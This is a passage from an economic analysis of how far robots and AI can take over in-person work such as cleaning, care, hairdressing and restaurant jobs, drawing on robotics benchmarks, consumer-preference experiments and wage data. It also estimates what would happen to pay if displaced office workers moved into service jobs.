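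Language models can now write persuasive paragraphs, another of Autor's examples, so Polanyi's paradox no longer separates office work from physical work. Moravec's paradox still does, though his explanation was probably incomplete. He thought robots mainly lacked computing power, and in 1991 he estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second, which a single leading AI chip now exceeds.

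Moravec expected that, between 2000 and 2010, robots would become able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found in February that no general-purpose robot had yet made pasta or a salad. More computing power was therefore not enough to produce the robots Moravec expected.

### Touch, clutter and missing data

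Handling objects leaves little room for error. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can safely be 10 centimeters off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. It also has to control how hard it presses. Physical Intelligence taught a robot to unlock a door with a key, but it took about five times as long as a person, and the company did not show it opening any other door. Soft objects are difficult because they change shape. The same company's robots successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95 percent of the time, and more difficult items such as jeans 75 percent.

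AI can recognize an object and still hold it badly. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model steering a robot correctly identified a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. The model lifted the pot with both hands once the testers told it to grip the handles.

Homes and customers' premises also differ from one another and change from day to day. A person can make a bed in an unfamiliar house, but a robot trained in one bedroom may fail in another. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), changes in the camera's angle or in where objects start out usually disrupt robot software more than changes in lighting or background. This is a problem for household robots because people leave their things in different places every day.

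Training data may be the biggest obstacle, because people rarely record how their fingers move when they pick up a glass. Robotics companies have to collect this data themselves, often by having people steer robots through a task. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and it succeeded 70 percent of the time. With messier starting positions, it succeeded only 40 percent of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

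Mistakes are also more dangerous in physical work. A clerk can correct an AI's letter before sending it, but a robot that falls on a child may cause an injury that can't be undone. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that BMW put extra barriers and partitions around a humanoid robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks goods from shelves, works in a zone that people do not enter. A robot doing a care worker's job couldn't be kept apart from people this way, because it would have to work right next to the patient.

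### How small errors add up

A physical chore usually consists of many steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole thing. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. For a chore with 30 steps, the results are:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 30 steps | Failures a day, at 10 chores |
|---|---|---|
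| 99% | 74% | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.3 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 0.03 |

A robot that does 10 chores a day, each with 30 steps, and gets each step right 99 percent of the time would need help two or three times a day. Customers may want much higher reliability. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, reported that buyers of industrial robots routinely rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot. They accepted robots that went six months between mistakes. For the household robot, six months is about 54,000 steps, so it would need to get each step right about 99.998 percent of the time.

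The calculation understates how often robots would succeed if they could notice and correct their errors. If a robot that is 99 percent reliable at each step caught and fixed half its mistakes, it would finish 86 percent of the chores. Office work also involves long chains of steps, but software can usually undo a step and try again, while a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

### What does an hour of robot work cost?

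Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, lists its H2 humanoid robot at $29,900, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Suppose, generously, that the H2 could clean offices as well as a janitor. If it lasted three years, worked eight hours a day for 300 days a year, and needed maintenance costing a tenth of its price each year, it would cost $38,870 in total, or $5.40 an hour.

A janitor who costs her employer $20 an hour looks expensive by comparison. But Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. If the H2 takes four times as long, the work a janitor does in one hour costs $21.60. If someone also has to watch the robot and help when it gets stuck, the cost becomes

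s × (h + w/k)

where s is how many times slower the robot is, h is the machine's hourly cost, w is the supervisor's hourly wage and k is the number of robots she can watch. The table assumes that s is 4 and w is $20.

| Robot's working day | Robots per supervisor | Cost of one janitor-hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | No supervisor | $21.60 |
| 8 hours | 4 | $41.60 |
| 20 hours | No supervisor | $8.64 |
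| 20 hours | 4 | $28.64 |
| 20 hours | 20 | $12.64 |

A robot can make up for being slow by working long hours, although the H2 runs for only about three hours on a charge and would need spare batteries. The cost of supervision matters more than the robot's price. If one person supervises four robots that each work at a quarter of her speed, her wages alone cost as much as doing the work by hand. The cost of checking AI's work limits its use in offices in the same way.

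Some households can already afford a home robot. The American company 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 or $499 a month, Salvador reports. The monthly fee is about the cost of three visits from a professional cleaner, at the American average of $175 each. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90 percent reliability would find a large market at around $20,000, but no robot can do this yet.

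### Changing the surroundings instead

Engineers often avoid these difficulties by simplifying a robot's workplace. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who noted in 1960 that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility. Robots install windshields on assembly lines, where every car arrives in the same position. Technicians replace windshields that break on the road, because that job involves broken glass and a frame in unknown condition.

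Amazon's warehouses are Autor's main example of removing variety from a job so that machines can do more of it. Workers used to walk among the shelves to collect goods. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, built low, motorized carts that drive under the shelves and bring them to the workers. The carts needed only a flat floor and uniform racks, and people still did all the grasping. Amazon's Vulcan robot has since taken over some of the grasping too, at close to human speed.

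Adapting a workplace to suit machines can be expensive. Moravec wrote that burying guide wires for factory vehicles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which paid off only in large factories whose layout rarely changed. Still, this approach has worked on a large scale. Salvador reports that about five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, and that most follow fixed routines.

In-person services may be automated earliest where the work can be moved to a more controlled setting. Hotels can send their towels to a laundry, where the towels are uniform and the folding table stays in place. In that setting, robots made by DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed inspection. A restaurant chain could likewise move its chopping to a central kitchen. Plumbers, however, have to work on pipes where they are installed,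 and nursing assistants have to adapt to each patient.

### Robots in autumn 2026

Independent tests give very different impressions of general-purpose robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines benchmarks into an index of how likely a robot-control program is to beat an older one called π0. The best program's score rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. Much of the gain came from two general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and language models now rank first and second.

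The same models scored zero on physical manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, which tests real workplace tasks such as making bubble tea and coffee, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The two results are compatible because a program can beat an older rival far more often than before and still fail at tasks like these. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

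In the best-known home test, held in September, the robot maker Figure sent its humanoids into 30 homes they had never entered to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version that had not learned from Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior. Both versions had practiced the three chores elsewhere.

To pass the tidying test, a robot had to pick up all 13 to 15 toys without a single safety intervention by a person, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. A robot that picked up each toy with 96 percent reliability would clear all 14 toys only 56 percent of the time, so its skill at each step may be better than the headline figure suggests. But the robot was slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). 极客公园's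 *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry dispute that the software can cope with new situations.

Few humanoid robots are doing paid work yet. Manufacturers shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The United States alone has more than 100 times that many home health and personal care aides. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, and some of those robots may be there mainly to attract visitors.

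Humanoid robots have more solid results in factories than in homes. During a ten-month pilot in 2025, Figure's robot at BMW moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company has begun offering home cleaning by humanoid robot. 1X planned its first American deliveries of home robots for 2026.

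It is often unclear whether a person is steering a robot. NEO's owners can book a remote expert to supervise chores the robot can't handle by itself. Loki Robotics, whose machines clean offices and campuses, has said that many unusual situations needed remote control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Figure stated in three of them that its robot was acting by itself, and the makers of five others did not say. At August's household robot contest in Beijing, organizers counted any run in which a person intervened as remote control and gave it half weight, according to Tao's *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026).

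Even if AI stopped improving, remote-controlled robots could weaken the case that in-person jobs may last longer. If a robot is reliable enough for someone in another country to steer it through a kitchen, cleaning could move abroad as call-center work did, because the worker would no longer have to be there.

### How did driverless taxis overcome the same obstacles?

In 2014, 11 years after classing city driving as non-routine, Autor wrote that Google's experimental car was still less flexible than it looked, and likened it to a train on invisible tracks. The car compared its sensor data with detailed maps that people had prepared by hand, and signalled its human operator to take over when the road differed from the map.

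Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By April 2025, it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain wrote that self-driving cars were widely deployed, though within limited areas and sometimes with people monitoring them.

Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that the driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a death or suspected serious injury. Waymo has an interest in that result, and there were too few miles to conclude much about deaths alone, since the US has little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. But the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

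Driving shows that a physical task can go from a standard example of what can't be automated to a commercial service in 17 years. But driving was one of the easier physical tasks to automate. A car has to avoid objects rather than handle them, roads have standard markings, and governments had spent a century adapting the surroundings to motor vehicles. Even so, the service spread city by city, whereas a chatbot company can reach every office in a country on the day it releases a new model.

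### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidized care robots for years because its population is aging and nursing homes struggle to find staff. Some prefectures offered more generous subsidies than others, and the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used this difference to separate the effect of robots from the possibility that homes with staffing problems were more likely to buy them.

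Economists found that care homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay was lower, which the economists thought might reflect a lighter workload. In later research that recorded the kinds of robots used, the link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed.

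So the robots complemented care workers, at least in this setting. But Japanese rules require a minimum number of staff per resident, which limited how far any home could replace people. Many of the machines also did little of the physical work. Bed sensors, for example, handle information, which has been easier to automate than lifting.

The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at one home try a lifting robot called Hug. They gave up after a few days because wheeling it from room to room was slow and awkward. Salvador summarizes a 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots, which found benefits for older people's depression and quality of life but also problems with usability and safety. These findings support using robots alongside carers, but they provide little evidence on whether a humanoid could wash or dress a patient.

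### Will AI shorten the lag?

The lag may be shorter because robots are starting to benefit from the methods that improved chatbots. Until recently, engineers usually trained a robot for one task at a time. Now most leading companies first train a model on a large, varied dataset and then adapt it, and Rivière and Denain see early signs that this works better than starting from scratch. Figure's results suggest that recordings of people can supply much of the missing data. The company says it collects about 35 minutes of human activity every second, equivalent to filming 2,100 people around the clock.

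Language models can also write a robot's instructions. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test designed by Artificial Analysis in which a model practices each task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes. If models become good at learning this way, companies will need far fewer demonstrations. Playground projects that, if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each.

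There are several reasons for doubt. Three months is a short basis for projecting a year. At $20 an hour, $12 would buy 36 minutes of a worker's time, so the robot would be cheaper only for fairly long tasks. Playground counts a task as mastered at 80 percent success, far below what employers accept. The remaining errors tend to be rare and varied, and engineers have to find them by running real machines. Earlier methods also caused excitement, but Moravec wrote in 1991 that each had produced simple showcase demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

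Even with excellent software, physical work would take longer to automate because it requires robots. Companies can copy a model to a million computers in a day, but factories have to build each robot, and someone has to repair it. Tesla began making production-quality units of its Optimus humanoid only this autumn. If building enough machines took an extra three years, the delay would matter a great deal to a janitor deciding whether to retrain, but it would be short compared with the decades between the first office computers and the decline in secretaries.

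Better AI will probably shorten the lag most in places that employers control, such as warehouses, laundries and large kitchens. The software needs less flexibility there, and one supervisor can watch many machines. Home care and repair work should take longer, because their surroundings vary the most and mistakes can injure people. Cleaning includes both kinds of work, since an office corridor at night varies much less than a family's bathroom.

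## When do people prefer a human to a machine?

If a robot could wash and dress an elderly man as well as a nursing assistant does, he might still prefer the assistant. Preferences like his could keep people employed even after machines can do the work, but only if customers act on those preferences. In surveys, most people say they value human work more. When researchers ask them to spend money, or to choose between a person and an AI, the preference is often much weaker and sometimes disappears.

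### Why customers want a person

Some customers want company and attention. A woman who pays for a home aide may enjoy the conversation as much as the cooking, so a robot that cooked as well as the aide but was worse company would replace only part of what she pays for.

Customers may also prefer a human because they want someone they can trust and hold responsible. Much of this preference would fade once they saw that machines made no more mistakes than people, as many passengers now accept driverless taxis. Customers can also hold the company that owns a robot responsible, since it can pay for any damage the robot does. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an agent, but among those who would pay, trust made no clear difference to the amount. Trust may therefore work like a threshold,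 so that customers who trust a machine enough to use it don't also need a discount.

Other buyers care who made the thing. A collector who wants a particular artist's painting won't accept a perfect copy, so this preference will remain however much machines improve. But it can't support many jobs if part of the appeal is that most people don't own such a painting.

Finally, the law may require a person. American states license hairdressers, nurses, therapists and public school teachers. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. These rules apply no matter how good machines become, until legislators change them.

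Licenses protect fewer jobs than one might expect. They restrict who may sell a service, so people can still legally ask a chatbot for advice about their marriages. Legislators could also allow AI to provide a service under a licensed person's supervision. Suppose a therapist sees 25 clients a week for an hour each. If she instead supervised AI sessions and spent 10 minutes reviewing each one, she could cover 150 clients in the same time, and a clinic would need six times as many clients to keep all its therapists. Rules that require a minimum number of staff, such as Japan's for nursing homes, protect jobs much better.

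Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much resistance to AI would remain if the technology improved. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes their survey of 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. People rated each job twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an AI that does the job better and more cheaply than a person. Support for automation rose from 30 percent of occupations to 58 percent.

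According to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), another 12 percent of occupations stayed off limits because people thought it morally wrong to automate them. On a seven-point scale of moral repugnance, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while switchboard operators scored 2.52 and file clerks 2.17. These ratings fit the expectation that AI will displace clerks before carers. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average, so small differences mean little. The ratings also measure what people think society should allow, which may differ from what they would use themselves. A parent who objects to robot childcare might still use it on a busy evening.

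### Imas on what stays scarce

In *What will be scarce?*, an essay from April 2026, the economist Alex Imas argues that the preference for people will support a large part of the workforce. He reasons that factories separated products from their makers, so someone buying a table doesn't need to know the carpenter, and a machine could replace him. If AI makes such goods very cheap, people will have more money for things whose value depends on who provides them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality in it. He says such sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He claims that workers' overall share of income will not shrink to zero, but not that it will hold up.

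His opening example is Starbucks, which sells a standardized product that machines can easily make. The company had cut coffee-shop staff, hoping equipment would make up for them. In 2025, its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that this "wasn't an accurate assumption," The Independent reported. Starbucks added baristas and brought back ceramic mugs and handwritten notes on cups. It also paused the wider rollout of its Siren equipment system, according to Wealth Professional's *Starbucks pulls back automation plan as sales fall and margins shrink*.

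The credit rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Starbucks to negative, partly because of the spending on staff, Fortune reported. A year later, Niccol said customers in every income group were coming back because Starbucks made them feel special (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Starbucks also simplified its menu and added seats, so it's hard to tell how much the extra baristas contributed. Niccol also complained that the equipment had not made up for the missing staff, a problem that better equipment might fix. Still, the case suggests that ordinary customers, not only rich ones, will pay for some hospitality.

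Imas's experimental evidence is mostly about exclusivity. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that people will pay more for a product when others are barred from buying it. In one experiment, they would pay roughly twice as much, although the product was the same and the researchers chose at random whom to exclude. In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-generated one by 21 percent.

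These results help explain the art market, but they are little evidence about nursing. A patient has no obvious reason to value her nurse more just because other patients can't have one. For care work, Imas's argument has to rest on company and attention, which these experiments did not test.

Philip Trammell, whose essay Imas discusses, raised a different objection in the comments. He wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because people kept inventing new things to buy that need no performer.

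### Do people pay more for human-made things?

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers showed people the same work labeled as made by either a person or a machine. People who thought a machine had made a painting liked it less and rated it as less beautiful and less valuable.

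To test whether people act on this, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small real-money market for computer games. In the first of three studies, 296 people each designed three simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI also redesigned the same starting games without human help. Players then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had offered more than that paid the random price and got the game. Players therefore did best by stating their true maximum, because overstating it could make them pay more than the game was worth to them, and understating it could make them miss a bargain.

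On average, players offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. Games by 180 creative professionals also sold for less than the AI's. Knowing who had designed a game made no clear difference. Players who weren't told offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and players who were told offered 6.0 cents more.

The estimates are imprecise enough that, going by the published significance level, Conlon and Schwardmann could have missed a preference for human-designed games worth up to 6 or 7 cents, which is a lot for a 37-cent game. The human designers also used AI to write the code, so nobody could buy a purely human product, and a one-minute game involves no contact with its maker. The experiment is good evidence that a "human-made" label won't protect most designers, but weak evidence about carers or hairdressers. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that buyers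 might care more if they knew the producer.

The surveys and the market involved different people and products, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how far stated preferences exceed real ones. But the difference is large enough to justify giving less weight to what people say they would pay.

### Is a person better at comforting people?

AI often does better than people when the exchange is written. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare replies to short accounts of personal experiences. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line volunteers, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

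Those raters were judging replies to someone else. In Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people chose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, then received a reply from that source. In the first three studies they imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving too late to see a dying father. In the fourth they described their own experiences. The last column shows how much higher they rated the AI's replies on a seven-point scale, using the average of six ratings in the first study and empathy ratings in the others.

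| Who wrote the human replies | Choices that went to a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants (study 1) | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Research assistants (study 2) | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Selected good writers and crisis responders (study 3) | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Other online participants (study 4) | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People preferred a human in every study, but only by a small margin. If paying customers divided the same way, human helpers would lose about two in five of them to AI. The AI's lead was smallest against the best human writers, so skilled helpers may be at less risk than average ones.

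Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that between 63 and 76 percent of people chose to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI instead of a human stranger. They expected a person to be more supportive but also more judgmental. In two of the experiments, the researchers then assigned each participant a partner at random for a five-minute chat, regardless of their choice. On most measures, people rated the AI above a human partner only if they had chosen the AI.

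Even so, talking to the AI made people more likely to choose AI next time, with 70.1 percent doing so compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations about personal matters also moved people's preferences toward AI. People who have never tried AI for support may therefore overestimate how much they would miss a human.

Before the 28-day study began, more participants preferred a human than preferred an AI for personal matters. Shi and colleagues think this may be because the question didn't specify a stranger, so people could imagine a friend or a therapist. If people mainly prefer humans they know, that would help home aides and hairdressers with regular clients, but not call-center agents, who are strangers to nearly every caller.

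### What do customers choose already?

Many young people now turn to AI for companionship or advice they might have sought from a person. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. AI doesn't seem to have replaced their friends, since about 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.

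Advice matters more than companionship for employment because people pay tutors, counselors and lawyers but rarely pay for friends. But many of these young people would otherwise have asked a parent or nobody, so the 68 percent is a poor measure of lost work.

Customers were giving up human service long before chatbots. They book flights online, and travel agencies employ less than half as many people as in 2000. Supermarket shoppers scan their own groceries, and in Friis and Riley's survey, public support for automating cashiers' work exceeded AI's ability to do it. The spread of self-checkout doesn't prove that shoppers like it, because stores decide how many staffed lanes to open. Still, a cashier or booking clerk provides little beyond the transaction, so customers probably lose little when a machine handles it.

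### Which services could support many jobs?

Elder care has the best chance of keeping human workers. Clients see the same aide for months, often when they are lonely or unwell, and the American public counts caregiving among the jobs machines should not take over. The occupation is also large, with 4.3 million home health and personal care aides. The main risk is that someone else often pays for the care. A government program or a distant relative may choose a cheaper robot even if the client would rather have a person.

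Teaching young children is similar, because they need an adult to look after them as well as teach them. The preference is probably much weaker for tutoring and adult courses. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework help, which is much of what tutors provide.

Therapy is harder to judge because people's behavior doesn't match their principles. They find the idea of automating it repugnant, yet Shi and colleagues estimate that around 25 percent of people use AI for emotional support. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that students were more likely to plan to see a therapist if they thought one could support them emotionally, and that cost also played a critical part. Human therapists will probably keep clients who have serious problems or can afford the fee, while AI serves many people who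 would never have paid for therapy. The profession would still be substantial, but it couldn't employ large numbers of former clerks.

Regular clients, touch, conversation and, in the United States, a license requirement all favor hairdressers over machines. There is little direct evidence of what customers would do if a machine cut hair equally well. Many who want a quick trim would probably use it, while those who enjoy an hour with a familiar stylist would not. Either way, the occupation is fairly small, with about 750,000 hairdressers including the self-employed.

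Restaurants employ far more people, but the preference for a human protects only some of them. Diners who go out for the evening may want a waiter, and the country has 2.3 million waiters. The 3.9 million fast food and counter workers have less protection, because their customers mostly want food quickly and many already order from a screen. Starbucks is somewhere in between. The 2.65 million cooks have the least protection, since most diners never meet them. Luxury restaurants can charge for a famous chef, but for most cooks the technical limits of robots matter much more than what customers prefer.

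## Can in-person work absorb displaced office workers?

Care agencies, restaurants and cleaning firms could probably hire many of the office workers whom AI displaces, since most jobs there require little formal training. But these jobs usually pay less than clerical work, and would pay even less if many people applied at once. In-person jobs that pay better, such as electrician or registered nurse, take years of training.

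### Why haircuts keep getting more expensive

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why some services become more expensive even though the work hardly changes, an effect economists call cost disease. Suppose a clerk and a barber each earn $20 an hour. The clerk processes 10 forms an hour, so each form costs $2 in labor, and a one-hour haircut costs as much as 10 forms. Software then lets the clerk process 20 forms an hour, and her wage rises to $30. A form now costs $1.50. The barber works no faster, but a salon that still paid $20 would lose its barbers to office work, so it pays $30 too, and a haircut now costs as much as 20 forms.

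People can still afford haircuts because an hour's wage still buys one. The number of jobs for barbers depends on how readily customers switch to whatever has become cheaper. The table shows a hypothetical economy of 100 workers who produce only clerical work and haircuts.

| | Clerks | Barbers | Spending on haircuts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 50 | 50 | $1,000 |
| After, if customers still want 10 forms for every haircut | 33 | 67 | $2,000 |
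| After, if they spend half their income on each | 50 | 50 | $1,500 |
| After, if they switch readily to the cheaper product | 67 | 33 | $1,000 |

The last row assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning that when haircuts become 1 percent more expensive relative to forms, customers buy about 2 percent fewer haircuts relative to forms. In this example, spending on haircuts rises if the elasticity is below 2, but the number of barbers grows only if it is below 1. Spending on a service can therefore rise while jobs fall, because the extra money goes to higher wages.

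Clerical work can't easily replace a haircut or a night nurse's care, so the real economy is probably closer to the second row than the last. Rising incomes also increase demand for some services more than others. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) contrast farming with health care and education. People need only so much food, so better machines led to fewer farmers, but as people get richer, they want to learn more and live longer.

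The example also assumes the clerk gets a raise. If the software's owners keep the whole gain and her wage stays at $20, the salon has no reason to pay its barber more. Cost disease raises pay in slow-changing services only when pay rises elsewhere.

### Service jobs grew after 1980, then stopped

In-person work has absorbed workers from routine jobs before. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013), David Autor and David Dorn found that the share of American working hours in service occupations, such as food service, cleaning, personal care and security, grew by about 30 percent between 1980 and 2005. Among workers with no college education, it grew by more than half.

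Autor and Dorn thought cheap computers were the main cause of the growth in service work. Firms used computers to replace people in routine factory and office jobs, which made goods cheaper. But customers did not see a cheaper television as a substitute for a restaurant meal, so they wanted more services too. Computers could not cook or clean, so workers without much education moved into service jobs, and pay there rose.

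To test this, the two economists compared local labor markets across the country. Places with more routine jobs in 1980 later adopted computers faster and shifted more of their less-educated workers into services. They also attracted more highly educated workers, and earnings there grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale. This is good evidence that services can grow where routine work shrinks, but weaker evidence about what happens to displaced workers, because the study followed places rather than people. Many of the new waiters may have been young people who would once have become clerks, much as young women found restaurant work after their cities automated the telephone exchange.

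That growth has since stopped. Deming and colleagues tracked five groups of service jobs as shares of total employment up to 2024: health support, food service, cleaning, protective services and personal care. All five shares stopped growing in the early 2010s. The shares for food service and personal care then fell in the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024. Apart from health support, service jobs have about the same share of employment as they did 20 years ago. The number of service jobs still rises as total employment grows, but no longer faster than jobs in the rest of the economy.

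The share of workers in office and administrative support fell by 12 percent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 percent in the next decade. Retail, which might have taken some of these workers, had 850,000 fewer sales workers in 2023 than in 2013. Most job growth was in well-paid managerial, professional and technical work.

Deming and colleagues think the stall most likely happened because low-wage workers became more expensive to hire, with technology at most an indirect cause. If so, displaced clerks would ease a shortage, and service employers might start expanding again. But this explanation fits the years after 2020 better than the early 2010s, when unemployment was still around 8 percent and employers had plenty of applicants. Customers may also have wanted fewer extra services than before, in which case more applicants would mostly lower pay.

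### What in-person jobs pay

The table compares median pay in several in-person jobs with that of general secretaries (those outside legal, medical and executive offices), who earned $22.86 an hour. The figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for May 2025, the latest available.

| Occupation | Jobs (thousands) | Median hourly pay | Compared with a general secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 861 | $17.07 | −25% |
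| Home health and personal care aides | 4,306 | $17.21 | −25% |
| Cooks | 2,651 | $17.62 | −23% |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2,210 | $17.71 | −23% |
| Nursing assistants | 1,449 | $20.32 | −11% |
| Medical assistants | 818 | $21.97 | −4% |
| Dental assistants | 388 | $23.11 | +1% |
| Electricians | 757 | $30.38 | +33% |

The size of the pay cut depends on the clerical job. A bookkeeping clerk who became a home aide would earn 29 percent less an hour, a customer service representative 20 percent less and a receptionist only 6 percent less. Receptionists may therefore find the change easier to accept.

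Comparing hourly pay understates what office workers would lose by moving into care work, because many care jobs are part-time. PHI (2025), a research and advocacy group for care workers, reports that direct care workers, mainly aides and nursing assistants, have median annual earnings of just under $26,000, and that 36 percent live in low-income households. A general secretary working full-time all year earns about $47,500, and a full-time home aide would earn about $35,800. A secretary who moved into a typical care job might lose about $12,000 a year to lower pay and another $10,000 to shorter hours.

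Care is also the only one of these fields clearly adding many jobs. The number of home aides rose from 4.0 million in May 2024 to 4.3 million a year later, while the number of janitors stayed at 2.2 million. Aides gained roughly two-thirds as many jobs as office and administrative support lost.

### What happens to pay when displaced workers arrive

Aides, cooks, janitors and maids hold about 10 million jobs at around $17.40 an hour. Suppose a million displaced office workers join them and no current workers leave. If demand for the services stays the same, employers will hire 10 percent more people only if pay falls. If each 1 percent cut in pay leads employers to hire 1 percent more people, pay has to fall by about 10 percent, to roughly $15.70. The necessary cut is about 20 percent, to $13.90, if employers respond half as strongly, and about 5 percent, to $16.50, if they respond twice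 as strongly.

The pay cut would affect everyone in these occupations, including people who never worked in an office. In the middle case, a full-time aide would lose about $3,600 a year. Where the minimum wage is above $15.70, pay could not fall that far, and some newcomers would not find jobs.

Growing demand could prevent much of the fall in pay. The care sector added about 300,000 aides in one year, so at that rate it could in principle take in a million people in a little over three years without cutting wages. But many of those jobs would otherwise have gone to young people, immigrants and former retail workers, who would have to look elsewhere.

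Pay for care work also depends on governments. In New York, Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for most home care, according to the Empire Center, a research group there. When a state sets the payment rate, extra applicants don't necessarily push wages down, but they also don't create jobs unless the state pays for more hours of care.

### What if the customers lose their incomes?

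Office workers are many of the customers at the restaurants, hair salons and cleaning companies that would have to hire their displaced colleagues. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study of Danish households that found that when someone lost a job, the household cut its spending by 30 percent of the lost income.

Suppose 200 office workers in a town each lose a $50,000 salary for a year. Their incomes fall by $10 million, and at the Danish rate of 30 cents per dollar of lost income, their spending falls by $3 million. If a third of the cuts hit local services, those businesses lose $1 million, enough to employ about 28 people full-time at $36,000. The town then has 200 more people looking for work and up to 28 fewer service jobs. Fewer service jobs would be lost if businesses also saved on ingredients and rent, and more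 if American households, which have less generous unemployment benefits than Danish ones, cut back more.

The employers also save $10 million in wages. If they charge their customers less, people elsewhere have more to spend. If they pay more to the AI company and its shareholders, new restaurant jobs may appear in San Francisco instead of the town where the clerks live. The total number of service jobs could then hold steady while the displaced workers' area loses some.

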